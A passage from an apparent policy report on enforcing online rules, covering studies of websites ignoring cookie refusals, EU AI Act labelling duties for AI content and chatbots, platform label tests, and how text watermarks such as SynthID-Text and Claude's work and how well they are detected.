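| Share of sites with a reject button | 65.4% | Not reported |
| Share of all sites with a banner | 21.7% | 23.4% |

The close match is partly coincidence, because the definitions and samples differ too. Singh and colleagues define a "fake opt-out" as cookies that persist after a refusal, whether or not they serve advertising or analytics. This definition is broader and could include harmless cookies. They also report that, in the smaller set of sites used to evaluate their tool, 58% of domains kept setting third-party cookies after an opt-out. That figure is much nearer to 65.4%, although it is unclear which domains are in the denominator.

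Bouhoula and colleagues found that 73.4% of sites with a banner set cookies before the user made any choice, while Singh and colleagues found 44%. Both studies divided by all sites with a banner, so the denominator doesn't explain the gap. It probably has more to do with which cookies each study counted. At this stage, the standard version of Singh and colleagues' newer test counts only third-party cookies, while the older test also counts analytics cookies that a site sets under its own name. Websites' practices may have improved as well, but we can't tell from these two figures.

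The samples are also smaller than the number of sites suggests. Of the 14,000 sites, about 12,100 loaded and only 1,960 showed a banner. The US results are based on 84 banners.

### Whether subtler tricks have replaced the old ones

Singh and colleagues argue that websites have dropped the old dark patterns, partly because of large fines, and now use subtler ones such as obstacles to withdrawing consent. They support this with a table showing five of the older patterns at 0% in all three samples, including banners with only an "accept" button, highlighted "accept" buttons, and refusal hidden behind "more options".

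The zeros are hard to believe. In the same table, 61% of EU banners either took more clicks to refuse than to accept or gave no way to refuse. Nearly every such banner must hide its refusal option behind another button or leave it out, yet the table lists both at 0%. Elsewhere in the paper, Singh and colleagues link two vendors to highlighted "accept" buttons and print a current banner that they mark as accept-only. The most likely explanation is that their software failed to detect these patterns.

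The table also lists withdrawal as "hard" on 275 EU sites, or 57%, but 275 out of 838 is 33%. The 57% is correct only as a share of the 480 sites where withdrawal was possible. The US and worldwide percentages are shares of all banners, so a reader who compared the three would wrongly conclude that withdrawal is hardest in the EU.

The tool's advertised accuracy of 99% also deserves caution because it comes from the easiest patterns, such as banners that do not define what a cookie is. Of the 500 test sites, 490 had that fault, so a program that flagged every site would have scored 98%. Singh and colleagues give no accuracy score for the two tests of cookie behaviour. They checked that a simpler crawler collected the same cookies, but this doesn't show that the cookies needed consent.

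Other studies suggest that manipulative banner designs were still common shortly before. Using a March 2023 list of popular sites, Bouhoula and colleagues found no reject button on 56.7% of the banners that had an "accept" button. Of the banners with both choices on the first screen, 67.7% styled them differently. By September 2024, fewer than a third of the banners that Dimova and colleagues followed had a reject option on any screen. These practices are very unlikely to have disappeared a few months later.

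Not all of the supposedly new patterns are new. In 2020, Matte and colleagues were already testing whether sites registered consent before users made a choice or after they refused. To show that one pattern had replaced another, researchers would have to run the same detector on the same sites at two dates. The closest available comparison covers sites that use the vendor Cookiebot. A 2022 study found that 66.4% of them ignored refusals, and Bouhoula and colleagues later found 55.2%. If this reflects a real trend, these sites were getting slightly better at obeying refusals.

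A weaker version of the claim has better support, namely that good-looking banners and obedience do not go together. Bouhoula and colleagues grouped sites by their popularity in each country:

| Popularity rank | Tracks without a banner | Banner lacks a reject button | Ignores a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1,000 | 24.4% | 54.6% | 70.1% |
| Top 10,000 | 34.4% | 57.6% | 64.2% |
| Top 100,000 | 49.2% | 63.8% | 56.1% |
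| Top 500,000 | 55.8% | 63.8% | 57.2% |

The most popular sites comply best with the requirements visitors can see and worst with the hidden ones, which Bouhoula and colleagues call a façade of compliance. The pattern might also have a more ordinary cause. Big commercial sites probably work with more advertising companies, so they have more trackers that they could fail to block.

### The same websites seen from eight places

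If the law affects hidden behaviour, a site should treat visitors differently depending on where they are. Tang, Bui and Shin (2025) tested this in October 2024 in *Navigating Cookie Consent Violations Across the Globe*. They began with 1,793 popular English-language sites that used banners from OneTrust or Cookiebot, and visited them ten times from each of eight places. Their crawler refused every category of cookie it could, reloaded the page, and recorded the cookies the browser sent to a server, which avoids blaming a site for an old cookie that sits unused in the browser.

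The two vendors keep a list of the cookies that each site has declared, so Tang and colleagues could separate cookies the visitor had refused from undeclared cookies, which the visitor never had a chance to refuse. The table shows five of the eight places.

| Visitor's location | Sites using refused cookies | Sites using undeclared cookies | Third-party cookies per site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 86.1% | 90.2% | 8.9 |
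| United Kingdom | 84.8% | 90.0% | 9.2 |
| California | 88.4% | 93.6% | 20.3 |
| Australia | 80.7% | 92.9% | 21.3 |
| Michigan | 84.7% | 94.2% | 29.0 |

The percentages are higher than those of Bouhoula and colleagues partly because a site failed if it set even one offending cookie in any of the ten visits. Nearly every site failed this strict test.

Ignored refusals are a misleading way to compare Michigan with Ireland. The measure covers only cookies that a site's banner lists, and Tang and colleagues think that sites keep more complete lists for European visitors. This could explain why Michigan looks slightly better than Ireland, although it has no comparable privacy law. A regulator who ranked sites by ignored refusals alone would reward those that listed fewer of their cookies.

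The number of cookies is a better guide to how much tracking people face than whether a site commits any violation. Visitors from Ireland get fewer than a third as many third-party cookies as visitors from Michigan. Strict law probably explains part of this gap, but Tang and colleagues point out that advertisers may also be more interested in Americans.

### Withdrawing consent later

European law also lets people withdraw consent after they have given it. For *Johnny Can't Revoke Consent Either*, Kancherla, Santos and colleagues (2024) accepted cookies on the world's most popular sites between March and June 2024, then looked for a way to withdraw consent and used it. They had to search by hand because sites put the option in so many different places. Only 8 of the 158 sites that loaded kept a permanent icon on the screen for withdrawing consent.

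Visitors could withdraw consent directly on 120 sites. On 69 of them (57.5%), analytics or advertising cookies were still in the browser afterwards. A leftover cookie doesn't prove that anyone is still using it, so Kancherla and colleagues also followed the messages that a larger group of sites with consent software sent to advertising companies.

The researchers found 136 sites that used the industry framework and allowed withdrawal. On 101 of them, at least one outside company received notice of the visitor's acceptance but not of the withdrawal. On 45 sites, none of the companies the researchers had detected received notice of the withdrawal. The researchers could see only messages that passed through the browser, so they may have missed some sent directly between companies' servers. But on 68 of the 101 sites, companies that had not received notice of the withdrawal went on to set cookies.

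The stored answer also wrongly showed consent more often after a withdrawal (22 of 136 sites) than after a first refusal (3 of 150). An advertising company that receives only the original "yes" could show that record to a regulator as proof of consent, even though the visitor has since withdrawn it.

### How much is deliberate

A crawler records what a site does, but not why. Much of the disobedience could be accidental, because installing a banner alone does not stop any tracking. Tang and colleagues read the instructions that OneTrust and Cookiebot give their customers. These tell the developer to load the vendor's program before all others and label each tracking script so that the program can identify which scripts to hold back. If the developer forgets to label a script, it runs regardless of the visitor's choice. For instance, Tang and colleagues refused "performance" cookies on the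 *Scientific American* website, and Google Analytics still loaded.

The vendors' software can also fail, because its scan for a site's cookies may miss those that load only in certain situations, such as when a page contains an embedded video. Websites also change often, and their owners may not order a new scan. Tang and colleagues attribute most ignored refusals to developers who installed the vendor's scripts incorrectly. They base this on the vendors' documentation and a manual check of some sites, but they did not ask the developers.

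Some failures are too odd to be deliberate. Kancherla and colleagues found a site with no banner that had stored a "no" by default and changed it to "yes" when they withdrew consent. Three related sites, including cisco.com, added a purpose to the visitor's stored consent after the visitor withdrew it.

Other choices look more intentional. Tang and colleagues found sites that labelled their "accept all" button "Close" or "Continue to Site". On about a tenth of the sites with optional cookie categories, the owners had marked some unnecessary cookies as "always active", so visitors could not refuse them. Bouhoula and colleagues suspect a mixture of ignorance and malice, which is probably right, but nobody has measured how much of each there is.

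Honest mistakes mostly lead to more tracking, rather than to blocking trackers that visitors had accepted, because an unlabelled script runs by default. Site owners also have a strong financial reason to find banner faults that reduce their advertising income, but little reason to look for faults that increase it. A site can therefore go on ignoring refusals for years without anyone having decided that it should.

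Which remedy would work depends partly on why a site ignores the visitor's choice. Larger fines or more frequent checks would deter deliberate cheating and give careless owners a reason to test their sites. Honest mistakes may be cheaper to prevent by having the banner software block every tracker until the developer has classified it. Regulators could also send owners the results of a crawl, much as noyb did with visible faults.

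### A browser signal in place of the banner

Another proposal is to let people state their choice once, in the browser, and make websites obey it. When a user switches on Global Privacy Control (GPC), for example, the browser sends each site a signal not to sell or share that person's data. California's privacy regulations require the businesses they cover to treat this signal as a valid opt-out. But *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026), a review of research on web tracking, notes that such signals are not yet widely adopted.

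The European Commission proposed a binding signal in Article 88b of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix Google lobbied* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, removed the article from its draft on 18 June 2026. *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten* (Dachwitz, 2026) reports that the removal followed intensive lobbying. Euractiv's *Simplification des bannières de cookies* instead describes the governments as wanting to postpone the measure. In September, 19 digital rights groups asked lawmakers to adopt it.

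The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, explains that this position is not law and places no duty on browsers. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, reports that the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027 and that its political camps were still far apart in October. As of December 2026, Article 88b therefore binds nobody, though it could return in the negotiations between the two institutions.

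A binding signal would solve some of the problems with banners. A site could not use colours or extra clicks to influence a choice that the visitor had already made elsewhere. Crawlers would also make fewer mistakes, because they could switch the signal on and watch the cookies without finding a banner and interpreting its buttons.

An opt-out signal would still depend on the website to stop its trackers, just as a click on the banner does, and users can't see whether it complies. They also can't see whether the advertising companies behind the site comply. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* describes a basic flaw in online advertising: sites contact these companies as usual, attach a note that the visitor has opted out, and rely on them to discard the data. A crawler can confirm that the site sent the note, but confirming that a company deleted the data requires access to its servers.

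The Council's text does contain a rule that is much easier to check. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that a site would have to wait four months after a refusal before asking again. Anyone could test this by refusing and then revisiting the site. The rule would spare people many repeated banners, but a site could follow it and still track everyone who had refused.

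## Visible labels on AI content and chatbots

An inspector can fault a missing AI label only after establishing that the content came from an AI system, and there may be no sign of that on the screen. Otherwise, labels ought to be among the easiest AI duties to enforce. A cookie banner can mislead because the important part happens out of sight after the click, but a "made with AI" label has no such second stage.

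### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 of the AI Act sets four duties to inform people and a separate duty to put machine-readable marks in AI output. It divides these duties between providers, who develop an AI system and offer it under their own name, and deployers, who use one professionally.

| Visible duty | Who bears it | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people they are dealing with an AI system | Provider | The fact is obvious |
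| Tell people that a system is reading their emotions or categorising them from biometric data | Deployer | Law enforcement only |
| Label deepfakes | Deployer | Lighter duty for evident art, satire and fiction |
| Label AI text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Deployer | A human reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility |

The other three duties also have exceptions for law enforcement. In every case the information must be "clear and distinguishable" and reach people by their first interaction or exposure.

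All four duties have applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law separate from the cookie proposals, gave companies until 2 December 2026 to meet the duty on machine-readable marks for systems already on the market before August. The visible duties had no grace period. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for small firms.

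Under the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a chatbot provider can't comply by relying on a line in the terms and conditions, a vague word such as "assistant", or a general statement that a website's services use AI. One prominent notice before the conversation starts is usually enough. Riskier uses, such as AI companions and health advice, are likely to need reminders.

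The Commission also expects a chatbot to disclose what it is whenever a user asks. This is closer to a rule about hidden properties, because an inspector can see a notice at a glance but has to question the system in many different ways to find out whether it ever claims to be human.

### The common icon

The labelling half of the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on 10 June 2026, gives deployers design instructions for making labels "clear and distinguishable". The label consists mainly of the capital letters "AI", and the Commission offers a free icon in three variants for companies that don't want to design their own.

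People must be able to recognise the label immediately, without clicking on anything. On a deepfake video, the label appears at the start, after any advertising break, and at regular intervals where possible. Audio deepfakes generally open with a short spoken disclaimer. Text has the label near the headline or in another clear place at the top. The code encourages deployers to state whether AI generated the content or only modified it. Its drafters describe the label as information about where content came from, not a judgement on whether to trust it.

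According to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* (2026), about 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July, around half of them small or recently established. That total covers both halves of the code, so fewer have promised visible labels. CADE lists OpenAI, Google and Meta among the signatories of the half on machine-readable marks, and Getty Images, Lufthansa and Lenovo among those of the labelling half. Regulators will focus on whether signatories follow the code. Companies that don't sign have to show another way that they comply, and can expect more requests for information.

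### People and platforms outside the duty

Many of the people who post deepfakes have no duty to label them. Someone who makes a deepfake in a purely personal capacity and shares it on social media falls outside the AI Act's labelling duty for deployers, unless such activity regularly earns them money. Platforms that only host other people's content are not deployers either. The Commission's guidelines only encourage platforms to preserve existing labels and help users recognise AI content, although The Next Web's *YouTube will now automatically label AI-generated videos* describes the Act as requiring platforms to label it. The EU's separate Digital Services Act lists prominent marking of deepfakes among the measures that very large platforms may take to reduce risks.

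China gives platforms a much larger role. Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, reports that platforms there have had to review and label AI content since September 2025. Under China's labelling measures, if a file's metadata identifies it as AI-generated, the platform labels it as such. If the metadata doesn't, but the user declares AI use, the platform labels the post as possibly AI-generated. If there is neither such metadata nor a declaration, but the platform detects signs of AI, it labels the post as suspected AI content.

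The Chinese approach depends less on the poster's honesty and more on the platform's ability to recognise AI content. Recognising it is difficult when users try to evade detection, and a platform that guesses will sometimes put a "suspected" label on a real photograph. The EU's approach avoids most such mistakes, because the deployer normally knows whether it used AI, but a dishonest deployer can easily leave the label off.

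### Few image generators add a visible label

Before the duties applied, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, tested 50 widely used image generators. The sample comprised ten systems from companies that ran their own models, 30 other apps and websites from the top search results, and ten tools on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The researchers asked each system for a picture of a PhD student and a deepfake of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. If a system refused the deepfake, they asked for a fake flood in Maastricht instead. They then saved the images and looked for labels.

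Four of the 50 systems (8%) always added a visible label. Another five added one that users could remove by changing a setting or paying for a subscription. Of the ten companies with their own models, eight used a machine-readable mark but only two used a visible label.

Visible labels are neither expensive nor difficult to add, so Rijsbosch and colleagues think companies leave them out because customers dislike them. Some smaller companies even sold subscriptions that removed the label. This is a weakness in the earlier invented chatbot example, where honest labelling cost barely more than faking it. Printing two letters on an image costs almost nothing, but a company that does so may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't label its images.

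But the 8% is not a compliance rate. Rijsbosch and colleagues treated the companies behind most of these generators as both provider and deployer. The Commission's later guidelines make whoever uses the generator professionally responsible for the visible label. An advertising agency could lawfully download an unlabelled deepfake and label it before publishing. The study does show that most users have to add the label themselves because the tools don't.

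### Tests on social media

Several groups have checked whether labels appear where people see AI content. For *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (October 2025), The Washington Post posted one video made with OpenAI's Sora to eight platforms, using their default settings. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was synthetic. The disclosure did not mention AI, and viewers had to click to open the video's description to see it.

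Indicator ran a larger test that autumn, publishing 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own AI tools.

Indicator's March 2026 follow-up, *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, used more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images (14%) and was the only platform that had not improved.

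Part of the problem is that platforms look for different signals. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media*, from the standards body behind one widely used kind of image metadata, reports that Instagram seemed to read that kind but not a newer industry standard, while LinkedIn did the reverse. A visible label can therefore go missing because two companies' software is incompatible, even when both have promised to support labelling.

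Another method is to search for AI content that other people have posted. For *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025), the research group AI Forensics manually examined the top 30 TikTok and Instagram search results for 13 hashtags in Spain, Germany and Poland in June 2025. About half of the AI content on TikTok carried a label, compared with three of the 13 AI posts on Instagram. The people who posted the content had added all but one of the labels, so the platforms themselves had detected almost none of it.

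Even people who are open about using AI often don't apply the platform's AI label. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Kuipers, which found that among videos whose hashtags mentioned AI, only 52% on YouTube Shorts and 38% on TikTok had the label. Since these creators weren't hiding their use of AI, a more prominent prompt in the upload screen might have prevented many of the omissions.

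Labels are rarer on misleading content. In October 2025, fact-checkers examined samples of posts from six platforms in France, Spain, Poland and Slovakia. Only 16.5% of the AI-generated misinformation had a visible label, according to Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe*. The organisation also gives figures of 14% for TikTok, 1.8% for Facebook and 0.9% for YouTube. These are probably each platform's contribution to the total rather than its own labelling rate, because they add up to roughly 16.5%.

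The gap between 16.5% and the 67% that the best platforms achieved in Indicator's second test is to be expected, because Indicator used mainstream tools, most of which attach a signal that platforms can read. Someone who wants to deceive people can remove that signal or choose a tool that doesn't attach one, and has no reason to tick a disclosure box.

All of these tests took place before August 2026, so they can't show whether Article 50 has changed anything. None of them covered chatbot notices. YouTube has since begun labelling AI videos automatically, whether or not the creator discloses them, which should raise the share of AI videos it labels.

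### Undisclosed AI in political videos

People who make political fakes have a motive to leave labels off. The Star's *AI videos have flooded social media. No one was ready* (2025) describes a TikTok video that showed the White House while what sounded like Trump's voice berated his Cabinet. The video had no AI label, and more than 3 million people viewed it within days, according to NewsGuard, a company that tracks disinformation.

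Article 50 would not necessarily require a label on such a video even in the EU, because the deployer's duty does not cover someone who makes a fake in a purely personal capacity. Labeling would be left to the platform, but The Star reports that platforms had until then relied largely on creators to disclose AI use, which creators don't always do.

### What labels do to belief

Labels can work when people see them. The Washington Post cites research by Dilrukshi Gamage and Arosha Bandara, who found that labelling content as AI-generated effectively informed people that it was fake.

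People may also read more into a label than it means. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (2024), Altay and Gilardi showed news headlines to nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. Adding an "AI-generated" label made people rate a headline as less accurate and made them less willing to share it, even if the headline was true or a human had written it. The effect was about a third as large as the effect of labelling a headline false. So people treated the label partly as a warning about accuracy, although the EU's code intends it only as a statement of origin. A publisher who labels accurate AI text may lose some readers' trust, which makes leaving the label off more tempting.

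Labels seem to have less effect on whether people interact with a post. Tubefilter's *TikTok's AI labels might not be effective* (2026) quotes two 2025 studies that found little or no change in engagement. AI Forensics likewise found no significant difference in engagement between labelled and unlabelled AI content on TikTok, though the two groups of posts may have differed in other ways. These findings are weak evidence against labels, because Article 50 aims to inform people, and a viewer who knows a video is artificial may still like it.

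A more serious worry is that labelling some AI content makes the rest look real. The best-known evidence comes from warnings about false news. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) showed 5,271 people a mix of true and false headlines. When some of the false headlines carried a fact-checker's warning, people believed those slightly less, but they rated the headlines without a warning as more accurate than a group that saw no warnings did. In a second experiment, about sharing, the effect disappeared once some true headlines carried a "verified" mark, which meant people could no longer assume that a headline without a warning had passed a check.

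AI labels could have a similar effect, though its size may differ because they don't directly indicate whether content is true. Some extra trust in unlabelled posts would be reasonable. In the AI Forensics sample, about a quarter of TikTok's top results contained AI imagery, and roughly half of those had labels. At those rates, 250 of 1,000 posts would be AI-made and 125 of them would be labelled. Of the 875 unlabelled posts, 125, or one in seven, would be AI-made. A viewer who sees no label should therefore lower the estimated chance that a post is AI-made from one in four to one in seven. A viewer who assumes that every AI-made post is labelled would lower it to zero and be wrong about 125 posts.

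### Labels that few people notice

Platforms can also label content in ways that few people see. In the Washington Post test, viewers had to click to see YouTube's notice. AI Forensics found that TikTok creators often disclosed AI use only in hashtags or descriptions, which the app partly hid. It also found that Instagram showed no AI labels to people using it on a computer.

Under the Commission's guidelines, a notice on content that falls under Article 50 would fail if people could easily overlook it in normal use, for instance because it is buried in a menu. But the code lets deployers vary the label's size, colour and typography as long as it remains clear, so somebody has to judge each doubtful case. Software can't make that judgment by checking that the letters "AI" appear somewhere on the page. Cookie regulators faced the same problem with faint "refuse" buttons.

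Making every label large and frequent has a drawback. The Commission warns of "banner blindness", in which people see so many notices that they stop paying attention to them. This could become a serious problem because the guidelines define deepfakes broadly. A realistic image of a person who doesn't exist can count, as can an AI-generated picture that makes a product look better than it is. If the same label appears on a flattering product picture and a fabricated speech by a minister, people may learn to ignore it on both.

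### When only the publisher knows

The duty to label text depends most heavily on the deployer's honesty. A newspaper that publishes an AI-written summary of a town council's decision must label it, unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. The Commission requires the reviewer to be knowledgeable, to examine the substance and, at a minimum, to check the facts. Correcting the grammar, running an automated review or merely having an editorial policy is not enough.

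Readers can't tell whether an unlabelled article is the work of a journalist, an AI draft that an editor checked carefully, or an AI draft that nobody read. The guidelines ask publishers to make public who holds editorial responsibility, but a name on a website doesn't show that the person read the article.

A fake review can save a lot of time. If a website publishes 100 AI-written articles a day and a proper check takes half an hour each, checking them all would take 50 hours a day, while skimming each for two minutes would take just over three. The website could lawfully avoid the checks by labelling the articles, but if readers distrust labelled text, it has a reason to claim the exception instead.

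Munch (2026) explains in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* that deployers that sign the code commit to having suitable policies for review or editorial control before publication. An inspector can read such a policy in a few minutes, but would need edit histories, records of how long each check took, or staff interviews to find out whether anyone follows it.

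## Machine-readable marks and watermarks

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark their output so that software can recognise it as artificial. The duty, which has applied to new systems since August 2026, covers text, images, audio and video. It seems similar to the duty to put a visible label on a deepfake, because someone with the right software can check whether a file contains a mark.

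The output must also be "detectable", and the marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible. This makes the duty work like a rule that targets hidden model properties. A detector that finds the watermark in an unedited 2,000-word essay may miss it in a short or edited paragraph, and may sometimes flag text that a person wrote. A checker needs many samples to measure how often each error happens, as well as access to the detector, which the provider controls. A company could therefore mark everything it generates with watermarks that hardly anyone can find.

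### Two layers of marking

The part of the European Commission's code of practice that covers marking calls for at least two layers of marking on images, audio and video, and on text in files such as PDFs, because its drafters concluded that no single technique meets all four requirements.

One layer is signed metadata, a note in the file recording that AI generated or altered the content. People can use the cryptographic signature to detect later changes to the note. The code doesn't name a standard, but IPTC believes that only C2PA, which camera manufacturers also use, meets the code's criteria. This layer is close to an interface rule, since any C2PA-aware tool can read the note. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offers a free web page for reading it, described in *Check if a file was made with Claude*. Ordinary handling, such as taking a screenshot, can strip the metadata.

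The other layer is an imperceptible watermark, a pattern in the content itself that remains when someone copies it. Plain text can't carry metadata, so the watermark is the only layer the code requires there. The requirement covers text longer than 200 tokens (words or fragments of words), or roughly 150 English words. *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a summary by the law firm Freshfields, interprets this as an exemption for anything shorter.

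Providers must also supply a detector, usually free of charge and open to anyone who might come across the content. Because detectors for text watermarks are less reliable, the code lets providers limit them to verified experts, such as regulators, journalists and researchers, until better ones exist.

The code doesn't set a pass mark for any of this. Providers must demonstrate "low error rates", but the code doesn't give a number. They must also test whether the marks survive common alterations and plausible attacks. Until recognised benchmarks exist, they can use their own, subject to review by the authorities. This gives providers a lot of choice over how they test, and a detector will get much better results on long, unedited essays than on short, edited ones.

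The European Commission lists 95 signatories to this half of the code, including Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Before the duty applied, Rijsbosch and colleagues tested 50 image generators and found adequate machine-readable marking in 38% of them.

### How a favoured-word watermark works

Text is the hardest case, because a writer can't hide a signal in a sentence the way software can hide one among millions of pixels. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, describe a simple method that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023. It makes small changes to the way a language model picks each token:

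1. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score for how well it would continue the text.
2. A secret key, combined with the preceding tokens, splits the vocabulary into a favoured list and the rest. The split looks random and changes from one position to the next.
3. The software adds a fixed amount to the scores of the favoured tokens, then draws the next token at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely to come up.
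4. Later, a detector with the same key rebuilds the lists for a passage and counts the favoured tokens.

Someone writing without the key will use favoured tokens only as often as chance predicts. If the favoured list contains a share γ of the vocabulary, a passage of n tokens should have about γn of them. The detector counts the actual number, g, and calculates

z = (g − γn) / √(nγ(1 − γ))

The top line is the excess over chance, and the bottom line is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance fluctuation. If γ is 0.5, an unmarked passage of 200 tokens would contain 100 favoured tokens on average, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. If the detector counts 120, z is 20 / 7.1, or 2.8. If a passage twice as long has the same proportion of favoured tokens, 240 out of 400, the standard deviation is 10 and z is 4.0. Unmarked text would score 2.8 or more about once in 430 passages,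 and 4.0 or more about once in 32,000. Longer passages are easier to identify because the excess grows in proportion to length, while chance fluctuations grow only with its square root.

A detector needs a threshold, the minimum score that counts as a detection. If a university chose a threshold that flags 1% of unmarked text and then checked 10,000 essays that students had written themselves, it would wrongly flag about 100. Raising the threshold to 4.0 would remove nearly all these false alarms, but the detector would then miss the 200-token passage above. OpenAI built a text watermark but withheld it in 2024, citing among its concerns that even a low error rate produces many false accusations at scale.

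The method also works only where the model has a real choice of words. After "2 + 2 =", a model will almost always write "4", whichever list that token is on. Code contains many such positions, because a different symbol would break the program. Suppose the watermark raises the share of favoured tokens from 50% to 60% wherever the model has a choice, but the model has a choice at only a tenth of the positions in a program. A 200-token program would then contain about 102 favoured tokens, and z would be 0.3, which is indistinguishable from chance. The program would need about 20,000 tokens for z to reach 2.8.

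### Google's tournament method

Adding to the scores of favoured tokens slightly changes what the model writes. Google's SynthID-Text, which the company has used in its Gemini chatbot since 2024, can avoid this by leaving the model's probabilities alone and changing only how the software draws tokens from them.

At each step, SynthID-Text draws several candidate tokens in the normal way. It gives each candidate a random-looking number that depends on the key and the preceding tokens, then runs a knockout tournament in which the candidate with the higher number advances. The winner becomes the next token, and more rounds make the watermark stronger. A detector with the key recalculates the numbers for every token in a passage and takes their average, which tends to be higher in watermarked text.

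Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains the watermark with a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". Both "overcast" and "grey" would fit, and normally a random number determines which one the model writes. With the watermark, the key and the preceding words determine it instead. The result might be "grey" in this sentence and "overcast" in the next, so neither word becomes more common overall.

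A small drawback is that, with one fixed key, repeated answers to the same prompt are more alike than they would otherwise be, although software can reduce this effect. SynthID-Text also has a stronger setting that does change the token probabilities. Neither setting can watermark predictable text well, because if the model is nearly certain of the next token, all the candidates in the tournament are the same.

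### Detection and quality in two open models

In 2026, Nemecek and colleagues tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two models that anyone can download, Google's Gemma-2-9B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They used the setting that leaves probabilities unchanged.

Each model answered 500 open-ended questions three times, once with the watermark and twice without. One unwatermarked answer used the same seed (the number that starts the random choices) as the watermarked answer. The other used a different seed, which showed how much two ordinary answers differ. The models also wrote programs for 364 programming problems under the same three conditions, with ten programs per problem in each condition.

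| Result | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarked prose detected at 200 tokens | 39% | 39% |
| Watermarked prose detected at 400 tokens | 59% | 56% |
| Separation score, full-length prose | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Separation score, code | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Programs that passed their tests, with watermark | 61.8% | 60.7% |
| Programs that passed their tests, without watermark | 61.4% | 63.8% |

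Nemecek and colleagues measured the two detection rates at a threshold where the detector wrongly flagged 1% of unmarked passages. The separation score is the probability that a randomly chosen watermarked passage scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

The detector would be a poor tool for checking short posts. It missed 61% of the marked passages at 200 tokens, the length at which the code of practice starts to require a watermark, and more than 40% at 400 tokens.

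Watermark detection in code stayed close to chance. Between 25% and 31% of the programs were identical, character for character, with and without the watermark. The programs were also very short, and fewer than 1% of Gemma's reached 200 tokens, so the experiment can't show how detectable the watermark would be in long programs.

The watermark had almost no effect on the quality of prose. Perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is to another language model, fell by 0.3% on both models, while changing the seed alone changed it by 1.5% on Llama. An AI judge compared answers without being told which had the watermark, and it rated most pairs as ties. The watermarked answers had an overall win rate of 50.1% on Gemma and 51.5% on Llama.

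Watermarking made no measurable difference to code correctness on Gemma, but it lowered the pass rate on Llama by 3.1 percentage points. Nemecek and colleagues had decided beforehand to treat changes of up to five points as equivalent performance. Because the margin of error for Llama extends slightly past five points, the test did not establish equivalence for that model. This gives users who worry about watermarked code a little evidence, though much less than their strongest complaints imply.

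### Why the public method doesn't settle how a product performs

The watermark in Claude or Gemini could work better or worse than these figures suggest. Anthropic describes its watermark as a version of SynthID-Text, and its explanation fits the setting Nemecek and colleagues tested. But outsiders don't know how strongly Anthropic applies it.

Nemecek and colleagues also don't know how the company's detector works. They used a simple average, while Google's public software also includes a trained detector, which may find more. Results could also differ by model, since a watermark is harder to embed when the model is more certain of its next word. All the prompts were in English, and earlier research found that detectability and quality vary among languages.

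It is also unknown how often products leave the watermark out. Anthropic says it doesn't apply the watermark where the model needs an exact word or symbol, and that code generally has less of it than other text. This is sensible for users, but Nemecek and colleagues point out that code falls under the same legal duty as other output. They add that no company has disclosed a cut-off or the share of its output that falls below it.

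The best evidence from a real product comes from Google, which compared nearly 20 million Gemini responses and found that users rated watermarked and unmarked answers about equally. Google ran the test itself, published only the overall results, and tested only the setting designed to leave individual answers unchanged. The comparison is good evidence that users don't notice the watermark, but it didn't measure how often a detector would find the watermark after someone shortened or edited a passage.

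### The dispute over Claude's watermark

Google had been watermarking Gemini's text for two years, with little public attention, when Anthropic announced its own plans in August 2026. All text from new Claude models would carry a watermark that users could not switch off. Anthropic applied the watermark worldwide because it had no lasting way to limit it by region.

Thousands of people joined the online argument within days, and the business press reported that some were cancelling their subscriptions. A tool claimed to remove the watermark received more than 10,000 stars, a kind of bookmark, on the code-sharing site GitHub in a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked.

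In its 14 August explanation, Anthropic answered many of the objections. Nemecek and colleagues later sorted the competing claims by what it would take to settle them. The table summarizes their results.

| Subject | Users' objection | Anthropic's assurance | What would settle it for Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | The watermark makes text worse, especially code | It has no practical effect on quality or content | Matched outputs with and without the watermark, which only Anthropic can supply |
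| Hidden additions | None listed | There are no hidden characters or extra tokens | Inspection by anyone who uses Claude |
| Identity | It secretly identifies users | It can't be traced to a person, organisation or chat | An independent audit of the keys, which needs new institutions |
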